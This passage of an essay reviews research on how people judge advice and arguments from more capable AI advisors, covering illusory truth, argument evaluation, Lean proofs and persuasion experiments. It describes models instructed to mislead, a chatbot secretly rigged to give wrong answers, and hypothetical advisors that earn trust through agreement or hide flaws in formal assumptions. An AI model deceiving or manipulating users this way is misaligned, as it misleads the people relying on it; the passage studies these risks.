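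The evidence that humility helps people filter out bad advice is weak. The difference between the correlations for the accurate and strongly pseudoscientific conversations was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers pooled the two pseudoscientific groups, but they call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. They used only one conversation of each kind. They also did not measure health literacy, and students who knew more about health might have been both humbler and better at spotting nonsense. Many students rated themselves near the maximum for openness to new evidence, yet about 60% of the whole sample said they preferred health sources that confirmed their existing beliefs.

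About 62% of the students correctly thought AI was involved in the conversation. They found the advice no less credible than the other students did, so they seem to have judged it by its content. Labeling it as machine-written might therefore have made little difference.

### Errors people know enough to catch

People can check advice against what they know only if that knowledge comes to mind at the right moment. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and two weeks later had them read stories containing errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people sometimes repeated the errors in answer to questions they had first got right. They had the knowledge to reject the errors but didn't use it, though readers may be less careful with fiction than with advice.

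Repetition can have a similar effect. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, apparently because familiar statements are easier to process. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and her co-authors found that this happened even when people knew whether the statement was true, contrary to what psychologists had assumed. They concluded that people often go by how easily they can process a statement and consult their knowledge only when that isn't enough to decide.

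A later paper, *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), disputes the order. In its reanalysis of the earlier data, a model in which knowledge comes first fit about as well. In a new experiment, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged whether 120 statements, including those 60, were true. Repetition made people more likely to accept even the most implausible falsehoods, though the effect was smaller than for other statements.

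In a second experiment, 126 people saw either a helpful or an irrelevant fact before each statement. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful facts made people much better at telling true statements from false ones. The gap between their judgments of true and false statements was 4.1 standard deviations after a helpful fact and 2.2 after an irrelevant one. Some of these facts may have taught people something new instead of reminding them of what they knew. Repetition had about the same effect after a helpful fact as after an irrelevant one.

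The new experiments favour the view that people rely first on what they know when they can recall it, but both sides find that repetition makes some known falsehoods more believable. This matters for someone who consults the same AI system every day, because the same mistake may appear in many answers. It is worth recalling what you know about a subject before accepting an answer, because the relevant fact may not come to mind unprompted.

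### Falsehoods chosen to fit

An advisor can also influence which facts come to mind. In another example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve does have one but expects Andy to doubt it if she says so, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Once Andy thinks about these visits, a girlfriend in New York seems much more likely to him. The reminder helps Andy if Barbara is right. But she could have said the same thing, with the same effect, if she knew that Steve was visiting his sick mother.

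A more capable advisor has more falsehoods to choose from and may be better at predicting which ones its listener will accept. Suppose a question has 30 possible wrong answers, and for each one you have an independent 90% chance of noticing a conflict with something you know. If an advisor gives one of them by mistake, you have a 90% chance of catching it. An advisor that wants to mislead you, and can predict your reactions perfectly, needs only one answer that you wouldn't catch. There is a 96% chance that at least one exists, so you have only about a 4% chance of catching the lie. None of the conversations in the Polish study was written with a particular reader in mind, so the students' success is weak evidence of how they would do against such an advisor.

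An advisor could also use agreement to earn trust. Suppose it makes eight unrelated claims that you already consider 90% likely. If you reason as in the Bayesian model, your trust in it will rise from 50% to 99%. If it then tells you something false that you consider only 10% likely, you will come to consider it about 88% likely. The advisor can do this without knowing the subject, as long as it knows your opinions. A system that training has made agreeable can gain the same unearned trust without any plan to exploit it, and its later mistakes will be more believable.

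One defence is to check whether an advisor's answer is right before trusting the advisor more for agreeing with you or less for surprising you. The simulated agents that kept their trust fixed did something similar, and it did not make them less accurate.

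## Evaluating the advisor's arguments

Someone who checks advice only against his own beliefs will reject many surprising truths. An advisor can sometimes overcome this by explaining her reasons.

Mercier (2010), in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, gives the example of Paul, a Frenchman with little interest in football, who hears that Brazil won the World Cup in 1964. He believes it because nothing that comes to mind conflicts with it. Valérie knows it is wrong, but Paul assumes that men know more about football and may not take her word for it. So she reminds him that France won in 1998 and that the World Cup takes place every four years. Counting back in fours from 1998 gives 1966 and then 1962, so there was no World Cup in 1964. Paul already knew both facts but hadn't put them together, and once Valérie has done it for him, he doesn't need to trust her to see that she is right.

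### What reasoning is for

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly for exchanges like this one, in which one side produces arguments to persuade and the other judges them. This lets speakers convince listeners who don't fully trust them, and lets listeners accept useful information they would otherwise have rejected. On the older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, reasoning helps a person think better alone by correcting mistaken intuitions.

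If they are right, people should be better at judging arguments than at producing them. A speaker wants to persuade her listener, so she looks for points that favour her side. She needn't look hard, because he will tell her which points he finds weak and she can then improve them. The listener loses out if he accepts a bad argument or rejects a good one. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory*, therefore expects people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's.

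The evolutionary part of this theory is hard to test, and an ability that evolved for argument could still be useful when people think alone. But experiments can test the theory's claim about how well people judge arguments, which is what matters for taking advice. Mercier suggested in 2010 that argument first evolved as a way for speakers to get past listeners' coherence checks. If so, arguments would lead listeners to accept more than they otherwise would, which helps them only if they can tell good arguments from bad ones.

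### How well people judge arguments

In a puzzle called the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Mercier and Sperber report that about 10% of people solve this kind of puzzle alone, but that 80% got it right in groups. Usually one member who understands the answer can convince the rest.

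The others might be following whoever seems cleverest or most confident. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) removed that possibility by showing people a single written argument from a stranger. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people's first thought is 10. In another, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know, since they aren't told whether Linda is married.

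After people had answered, the researchers showed them an argument for a different answer, which an earlier participant had written.

| Puzzles | Wrong at first, changed to the right answer | Right at first, changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bat and ball and two similar puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Paul, Linda and Patrick | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| The same, with arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

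The people who resisted the bad arguments had already solved the puzzle, whereas someone who asks for advice usually hasn't, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to that situation. Trouche and his colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer is then that there is no way to know, and the argument for "yes" no longer works. Only one of the 26 people who had said there was no way to know changed their answer after seeing that argument. When the same argument was valid, 21 of 50 people had changed theirs. Discrimination was therefore 42% minus 4%, or 38 percentage points. The groups were small, but people were clearly responding to the logic and not just to the wording.

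About a third of those who got the original married-couple puzzle wrong said they were as sure of their answer as of anything they believed, but confident people were as likely as hesitant ones to change their minds.

The researchers also had students in Switzerland solve the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which someone had already found the right answer adopted it, although in four of them that person was not the most confident member. Of the 55 students whose groups got it right, 31 went on to solve two new puzzles of the same type alone, including one with a different answer. Those 31 had evidently understood the argument instead of just deferring to a classmate.

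Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers.

People are harder on arguments they think someone else wrote. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people gave reasons for their answers to logic problems and then judged what they thought were other people's reasons. One set was secretly their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the reasons they had given minutes earlier, and they were more likely to do so if their answer had been wrong. But about half the participants did notice, and the researchers left them out, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points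 out. Those who noticed tended to be better reasoners, so the rest may just not have been paying much attention.

Good arguments don't always persuade people, even on puzzles. In the table, more than half of the people who were wrong kept their answer after reading a correct argument. When Trouche and his colleagues gave groups of ten-year-olds a problem about a stamp collector's trades, someone found the right answer in 13 groups, but only 8 of those groups settled on it. Confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed.

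The most worrying exception for someone with a much smarter advisor comes from an older study by Levin and Druyan, in which discussing a physics problem made 13-year-olds' answers worse. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which is how fast something turns. Trouche and colleagues think the children had never come across this distinction, and that without it the arguments for the wrong answer were more sensible. People can judge an argument well only if they have the concepts it requires.

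### Hard to find, easy to check

The puzzles show that people can often follow a solution they couldn't have found. For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding it.

If you look for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 by dividing by each prime number in turn, you will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. But if someone tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers in France and the United States split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors. The calculation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the factors in far less than a second.

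As with the combination to a safe, a wrong answer will fail the check however clever or dishonest the advisor is.

Most advice is harder to check. Suppose a delivery company asks for a route that visits 50 towns. If the advisor claims that its route is under 1,000 miles, the company can add up the distances. If it claims that no shorter route exists, the company would have to rule out every alternative, and there are far too many to try. People usually want to know what is best for them, so they often ask for the second kind of claim. They can still check whether a suggestion is better than their own plan, which may be enough.

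### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can establish that no better route exists, or that something is impossible. But a long proof may contain a mistake that even experts overlook. One solution is to write the proof in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked, regardless of how skilled or honest the author is. Lean's kernel, the part that does this checking, is small enough for specialists to examine closely.

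AI systems now write proofs of this kind for major open problems, including VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of it on November 23, both with versions for Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in his field so far in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

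The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each quantity combines about 2.4 quintillion products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. Both companies' systems proved that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication. More precisely, the number of steps it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the grid.

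Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement means what people think it means, which is easy to get wrong. For example, in Lean's ordinary whole numbers, which don't include negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean also defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. Mathematicians chose these conventions for convenience, and experienced users know them, but someone who doesn't might take a true formal statement to mean something false.

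Mistakes in the assumptions are more serious. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to prove that a train will always stop before a red signal. If the formal statement assumes that the wheels never slip, Lean may accept a valid proof that doesn't apply when rain makes the rails slippery. If the assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any claim, including that the train stops instantly. A dishonest advisor could therefore try to mislead the engineer with the formal statement, even if it couldn't get an invalid proof past Lean.

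For VP ≠ VNP, experts have to check that the formal definitions of the permanent, a calculation and the number of steps match the ones mathematicians use. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since the definitions are far shorter and many are standard. But most people can't read the definitions or the proof, so they have to rely on experts who have read the definitions, and the program doesn't help them decide which experts to trust.

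Nobody can yet state most everyday advice formally, so a proof checker such as Lean can't verify it. There is no agreed definition of a good career or a fair tax system, and people would also have to judge any definition the advisor proposed.

### Learning from a stronger reasoner

A checked proof shows that a result is true. People may still not understand why, though experts sometimes can. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, a paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams dated October 5, 2026, refutes two standard assumptions in computer science. One concerned deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. The paper reduces it to 1.9992. The other concerned finding the shortest routes between every pair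 of points in a network, where the paper reduces the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

The improvement is tiny in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even with no other overheads. But researchers had relied on the two assumptions, now known to be false, to argue that many other problems have no substantially faster solution.

In a note on the write-up that month, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had then simplified and strengthened it. They could hardly have done so without understanding it. The conclusion contradicted what specialists had long assumed, so checking coherence alone would have counted against it, but Vassilevska Williams and Alman could also judge the proof. Both are specialists in this area, though, so the case shows what the best-placed human judges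 can do, not what an ordinary user could.

Some skilled systems can't give arguments for their choices. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, can't explain its moves in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and her colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal workings for ideas that humans might not know. They kept only ideas that differed from those in human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these ideas. The players first tried to find the best moves alone, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

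The experiment had only four players, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. The researchers also counted a move as right if AlphaZero would have played it. The grandmasters therefore learned to think more like the program, but the reason to believe its moves were good is that it plays better than they do. Since the researchers had discarded ideas that another program couldn't learn, the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could understand.

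### Premises that people take on trust

In a logic puzzle, the listener has all the facts and only has to work out what follows from them. Everyday arguments also depend on facts he doesn't know and can't easily look up.

Someone who is missing a relevant fact may find a bad argument convincing. Thinking harder about its logic won't help them, and they may not realise that there is a fact to look for. Some people argue, for example, that fire can't have brought down the World Trade Center in 2001 because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. That premise is true, but steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, far below its melting point, so a building can collapse without any steel melting.

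A more capable advisor knows more relevant facts that it can leave out, and it can also build an argument so long that the listener misses the flaw in it. When the advisor leaves facts out, the listener's skill at judging logic may give him false confidence, because he correctly sees that the conclusion follows from what he was told.

### Good reasons or many reasons

The largest study of what makes AI persuasive suggests that supplying facts matters a great deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers told each model which side to argue for and gave it one of eight instructions on how to persuade. They then measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale.

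The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

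Hackenburg and his colleagues used an AI system to check more than 466,000 of the claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy generally fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

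| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 1 | about 7 |

The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up than when they told it to use facts. This was a fairly weak test, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found some support for the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. Still, people who heard roughly seven false claims in a conversation changed their views more than people who heard one, so whatever checking they did wasn't enough to protect them.

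It can be reasonable to find 20 pieces of evidence more convincing than five. If a friend looks into a question with an open mind and finds 20 points on one side and two on the other, that count is evidence for the first side. The count is much weaker evidence if the speaker has already chosen a side and can find 20 points for either. The models in this study argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them. People also had little time to judge each point. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, which would leave about 20 seconds for each of 25 claims.

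Earlier research suggests that people judge arguments more carefully when they have something at stake. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1979 experiment in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a new final exam. Students who would have to take it found strong arguments much more persuasive than weak ones. In a 1984 experiment by the same psychologists, students whom the exam wouldn't affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Many people in the AI study may have been more like the unaffected students, since they were paid to discuss an issue that the researchers had picked.

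People respond to arguments against their own side. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But political questions seldom have a right answer, so studies like this can't show whether people respond more to arguments for true conclusions than for false ones.

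### Conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to answering that question. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. Costello and his colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to change them had failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. An AI system can respond to a person's particular reasons for believing a theory.

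According to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), belief fell even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched and important to their identity, though less than among others. Costello told Axios that the method was not a miracle cure. After an average reduction, someone who was 80% sure of a theory would still be about 64% sure.

The model argued for the truth in every conversation, so the experiment couldn't show whether bad reasons would have worked as well as good ones. A follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), tested this by telling some models to argue for conspiracy theories instead of against them. These models raised belief in the theories, and on average, arguing against a theory had no inherent advantage over arguing for it.

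People showed little or no ability to tell true conclusions from false ones, as measured by their average change in belief. By contrast, an invalid argument about the marriage puzzle persuaded almost nobody, because people had everything they needed to see that it failed, whereas a person discussing a conspiracy theory has to rely on the advisor for most of the facts.

Other results from the follow-up are more encouraging. Arguments against conspiracy theories were more likely to cause very large changes of mind, and the effects of the misleading conversations were reversible. People also seemed more cautious in public than in private. When the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory changed what people were willing to post on social media about three times as much as arguing for one did. Perhaps people check a claim more carefully when their reputation depends on it,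 but they may also have been embarrassed to post a conspiracy theory they had come to believe.

GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories in the large majority of cases and gave highly accurate information. Its developer's training, rather than users' own judgement, protected the people who talked to it. This result is consistent with Mercier's theory that discussion improves people's beliefs only if the participants share some incentives, such as wanting to find the right answer. A model following instructions to mislead does not share those incentives.

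### Refusing arguments one can't assess

A person who knows he can't tell good arguments from bad ones on some subject could decide not to let them influence him. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this "epistemic learned helplessness" in an essay first published in 2013. Psychologists say an animal has "learned helplessness" when it stops trying to escape because its earlier attempts failed.

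Alexander describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's drastic revision of ancient history. He then read a rebuttal and found that convincing too, until he read a reply to it. After several rounds of this, and after finding other, contradictory theories equally persuasive, he concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless on this subject. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, he reasons, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. He decided to believe what most professional historians and archaeologists believe.

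Bayes' rule shows how much a convincing argument should change your mind when arguments for true claims convince you only slightly more often than arguments for false ones. Suppose you think a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and you find 80% of arguments for true claims of this kind convincing. The size of the change then depends on how often arguments for false claims convince you.

| Arguments for false claims that convince you | What your 10% should become after a convincing argument |
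|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 64% |

The first row describes Alexander's situation with ancient history, while people judging logic puzzles are nearer the last. An advisor that is better at arguing for falsehoods moves its listener toward the first row, even if his judgement hasn't changed. The rule therefore lets him take a very capable system's arguments seriously on subjects where he would notice a bad one, and give them little weight elsewhere.

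People can test roughly how well they judge the system's arguments. They could choose disputes that experts have settled but whose outcomes they don't know, and have the system argue for a side picked at random. If they accept the wrong conclusions about as often as the right ones, they should stop relying on their judgement of arguments in that subject. The test may overstate their ability if the system has its own reasons to mislead them later and argues less skilfully during the test.

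A listener who refuses arguments he can't assess loses the most when the advisor is honest and knows much more than he does. Suppose the advisor offers him 100 such arguments, and 95 of them have true conclusions. If he ignores them all, he avoids five mistakes but learns nothing from the other 95. The ones he most needs to hear may be those that contradict accepted opinion, since he could have learned the rest from ordinary experts. If everyone behaved this way, new ideas would spread only among the few people able to judge them. Alexander himself still trusts his own reasoning on most questions, and refuses arguments only on subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

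The rule is also easy to apply unfairly. People examine arguments most closely when they dislike the conclusion, so they may dismiss an unwelcome argument as too clever to trust and accept a welcome one that is just as hard to assess. To guard against this, listeners can decide which subjects are beyond them before hearing the advisor's arguments.

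## What people do when machines advise them

Few people work out which subjects are beyond them before they ask a machine for advice. Psychologists were studying how people respond to such advice long before there were chatbots, and for most of that time they worried that people would ignore advice that was better than their own judgment. Recent experiments have given them reason to worry that people will rely on machines too much.

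### How far people move

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. Researchers divide how far the person moved by how far they would have had to move to adopt the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess from a photograph that someone weighs 183 pounds. Your advisor says 163, and you change your answer to 174. You have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so your weight on advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if you had kept your first answer and 1 if you had adopted the advisor's.

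When the advisor is another person picked at random, people generally do best to average the advisor's estimate with their own, because the two people's errors partly cancel out. But people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice, as Logg, Minson and Moore note in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019).

This stubbornness does little harm when you and your advisor are equally accurate. If you both have a typical error of 10 pounds, and your errors are independent, averaging your estimates cuts your error to about 7.1 pounds, and moving 30% of the way toward hers cuts it to about 7.6. It does much more harm when the advisor is far more accurate than you. If her typical error is only 2 pounds, moving 30% of the way leaves you with an error of about 7, whereas adopting her estimate would cut it to 2.

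Weight on advice doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. To measure that, researchers have to give people both kinds and compare how they respond.

### Aversion and appreciation

Simple formulas were giving better advice than experts decades before anyone could talk to a computer. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which experts and statistical formulas forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Many of the experts reacted with disbelief, and businesses were slow to adopt formulas. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

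Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and because of those mistakes. If your satnav sends you into traffic on the way to work, you may stop using it, even though you would forgive yourself for choosing the same route.

In their first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast that came close.

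In all five studies by Dietvorst and his colleagues, the model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Similarly, the three-year-olds in the naming experiments distrusted any speaker who made a mistake, so they could not choose between two imperfect speakers.

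Four years later, Logg and her colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. They told half that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm took the average. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people. People also preferred algorithms when forecasting songs' chart positions and guessing how attractive one stranger would find another. Researchers in the field whom Logg and her colleagues surveyed had expected people to prefer human advice.

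The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and her colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen either forecaster perform chose the algorithm more often than the human. The aversion appeared after people had watched the algorithm make mistakes, which nobody in the photograph experiment had done.

The studies also gave people different alternatives to the algorithm. Dietvorst and his colleagues mostly made people choose between the algorithm and themselves. People tend to overrate their own judgement, so someone who chooses himself over an algorithm may have nothing against algorithms. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. They also found that national security professionals who make forecasts for a living used the algorithm's advice less than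 ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

People seem more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and his co-authors, found that being able to adjust the algorithm's forecasts even slightly was enough.

### Preferring one advisor and following another

People's stated preferences don't reliably predict whose advice they follow. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) describes three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their advisor, most picked the professional. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what an AI system can do until they see its recommendations.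 Showing participants how their investments were doing along the way reduced ChatGPT's advantage, which fits the 2015 finding that people become less keen on a machine once they see results. Short-term results are a bad reason to change investment advisors, since a sound choice can easily lose money for a while.

In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2023) used the estimate-and-revise method. Participants decided how much to invest, saw advice from a person or an AI system, and decided again, over about 30 rounds. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for humans), participants in the first experiment averaged 57. Yet the weight they put on advice averaged 0.43 and did not differ between the two kinds of advisor. A second, larger experiment gave the same result. Musso (2024), reporting on all 716 participants, concluded that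 preferring a source and using it are independent. This slightly overstates the result, because people with strong preferences did use their favoured source more.

Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI, or whom they would consult, may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI will influence them. People who would rather talk to a human can still change their views just as much when the advice comes from a machine. Giving both advisors equal weight would be sensible if they were equally good, but these studies don't show what people would do if one of them started to give bad advice.

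### When half the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that, like the bat-and-ball problem, have a tempting wrong answer. In three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at these puzzles. On most attempts, they could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It sounded confident and gave a short explanation in both cases.

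In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The lower two figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their discrimination was 12.9 points. The next table gives the same calculation for all three experiments.

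| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

These scores are low for puzzles whose answers people can check. Anyone who adds up the prices can see that a 10-cent ball is wrong. People given 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference between the timed and untimed groups could have been due to chance.

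Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The follow rates don't quite establish that. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably made the one tempting mistake the puzzles are built around. Some of those who "followed" the chatbot's wrong answers would therefore have given the same answers without it. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. A person can also read an explanation carefully and find it convincing, which from the outside looks the same as not reading it.

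The third experiment is stronger evidence that people weren't trying very hard. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so general suspicion can't explain the difference. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave introduced the pay and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which helped, and people outside the laboratory seldom get either so promptly.

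Motivation made this group better at rejecting wrong advice, but they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to give the wrong answer, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to do without it.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with it and 65% without, although about half its answers were wrong, and people who received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident. People who said they trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer in the first experiment, but not in the second.

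It was reasonable for people to use the chatbot. Without the sabotage, GPT-4o would probably have got many of these puzzles right, and participants had no reason to expect sabotage. We can work out from the first table how reliable the chatbot needed to be for access to help. If it gives the right answer to a fraction *q* of the puzzles, people solve 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) percent of them. This exceeds the 45.8% they managed alone whenever *q* is above about 0.36. At the experiment's rate of one half, they solved about 51%, slightly more than they did alone, though they did worse on the puzzles where the chatbot misled them.

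Planting errors was the only practical way to collect enough of them, but planted errors may not resemble the ones a system makes on its own. Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers that people already find tempting. Natural errors could be stranger and easier to notice, or they could be subtle and appear in long answers that nobody checks.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who can't judge an answer can say that he doesn't know instead of accepting or rejecting it. The puzzle experiments didn't measure whether people do this, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reported five experiments that did, with 3,132 people.

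Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Such details seldom appear in online text, so language models tend to invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. (More advanced models often got the easier questions right, but all three that the researchers tried failed to say what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.)

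In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI system and 6% when they had one. The system sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the share of questions declined fell from 44% without the system to 3% with it. Their next experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

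| | "Don't know" | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no pay | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no pay | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, pay | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, pay | 2% | 17% | 74 |

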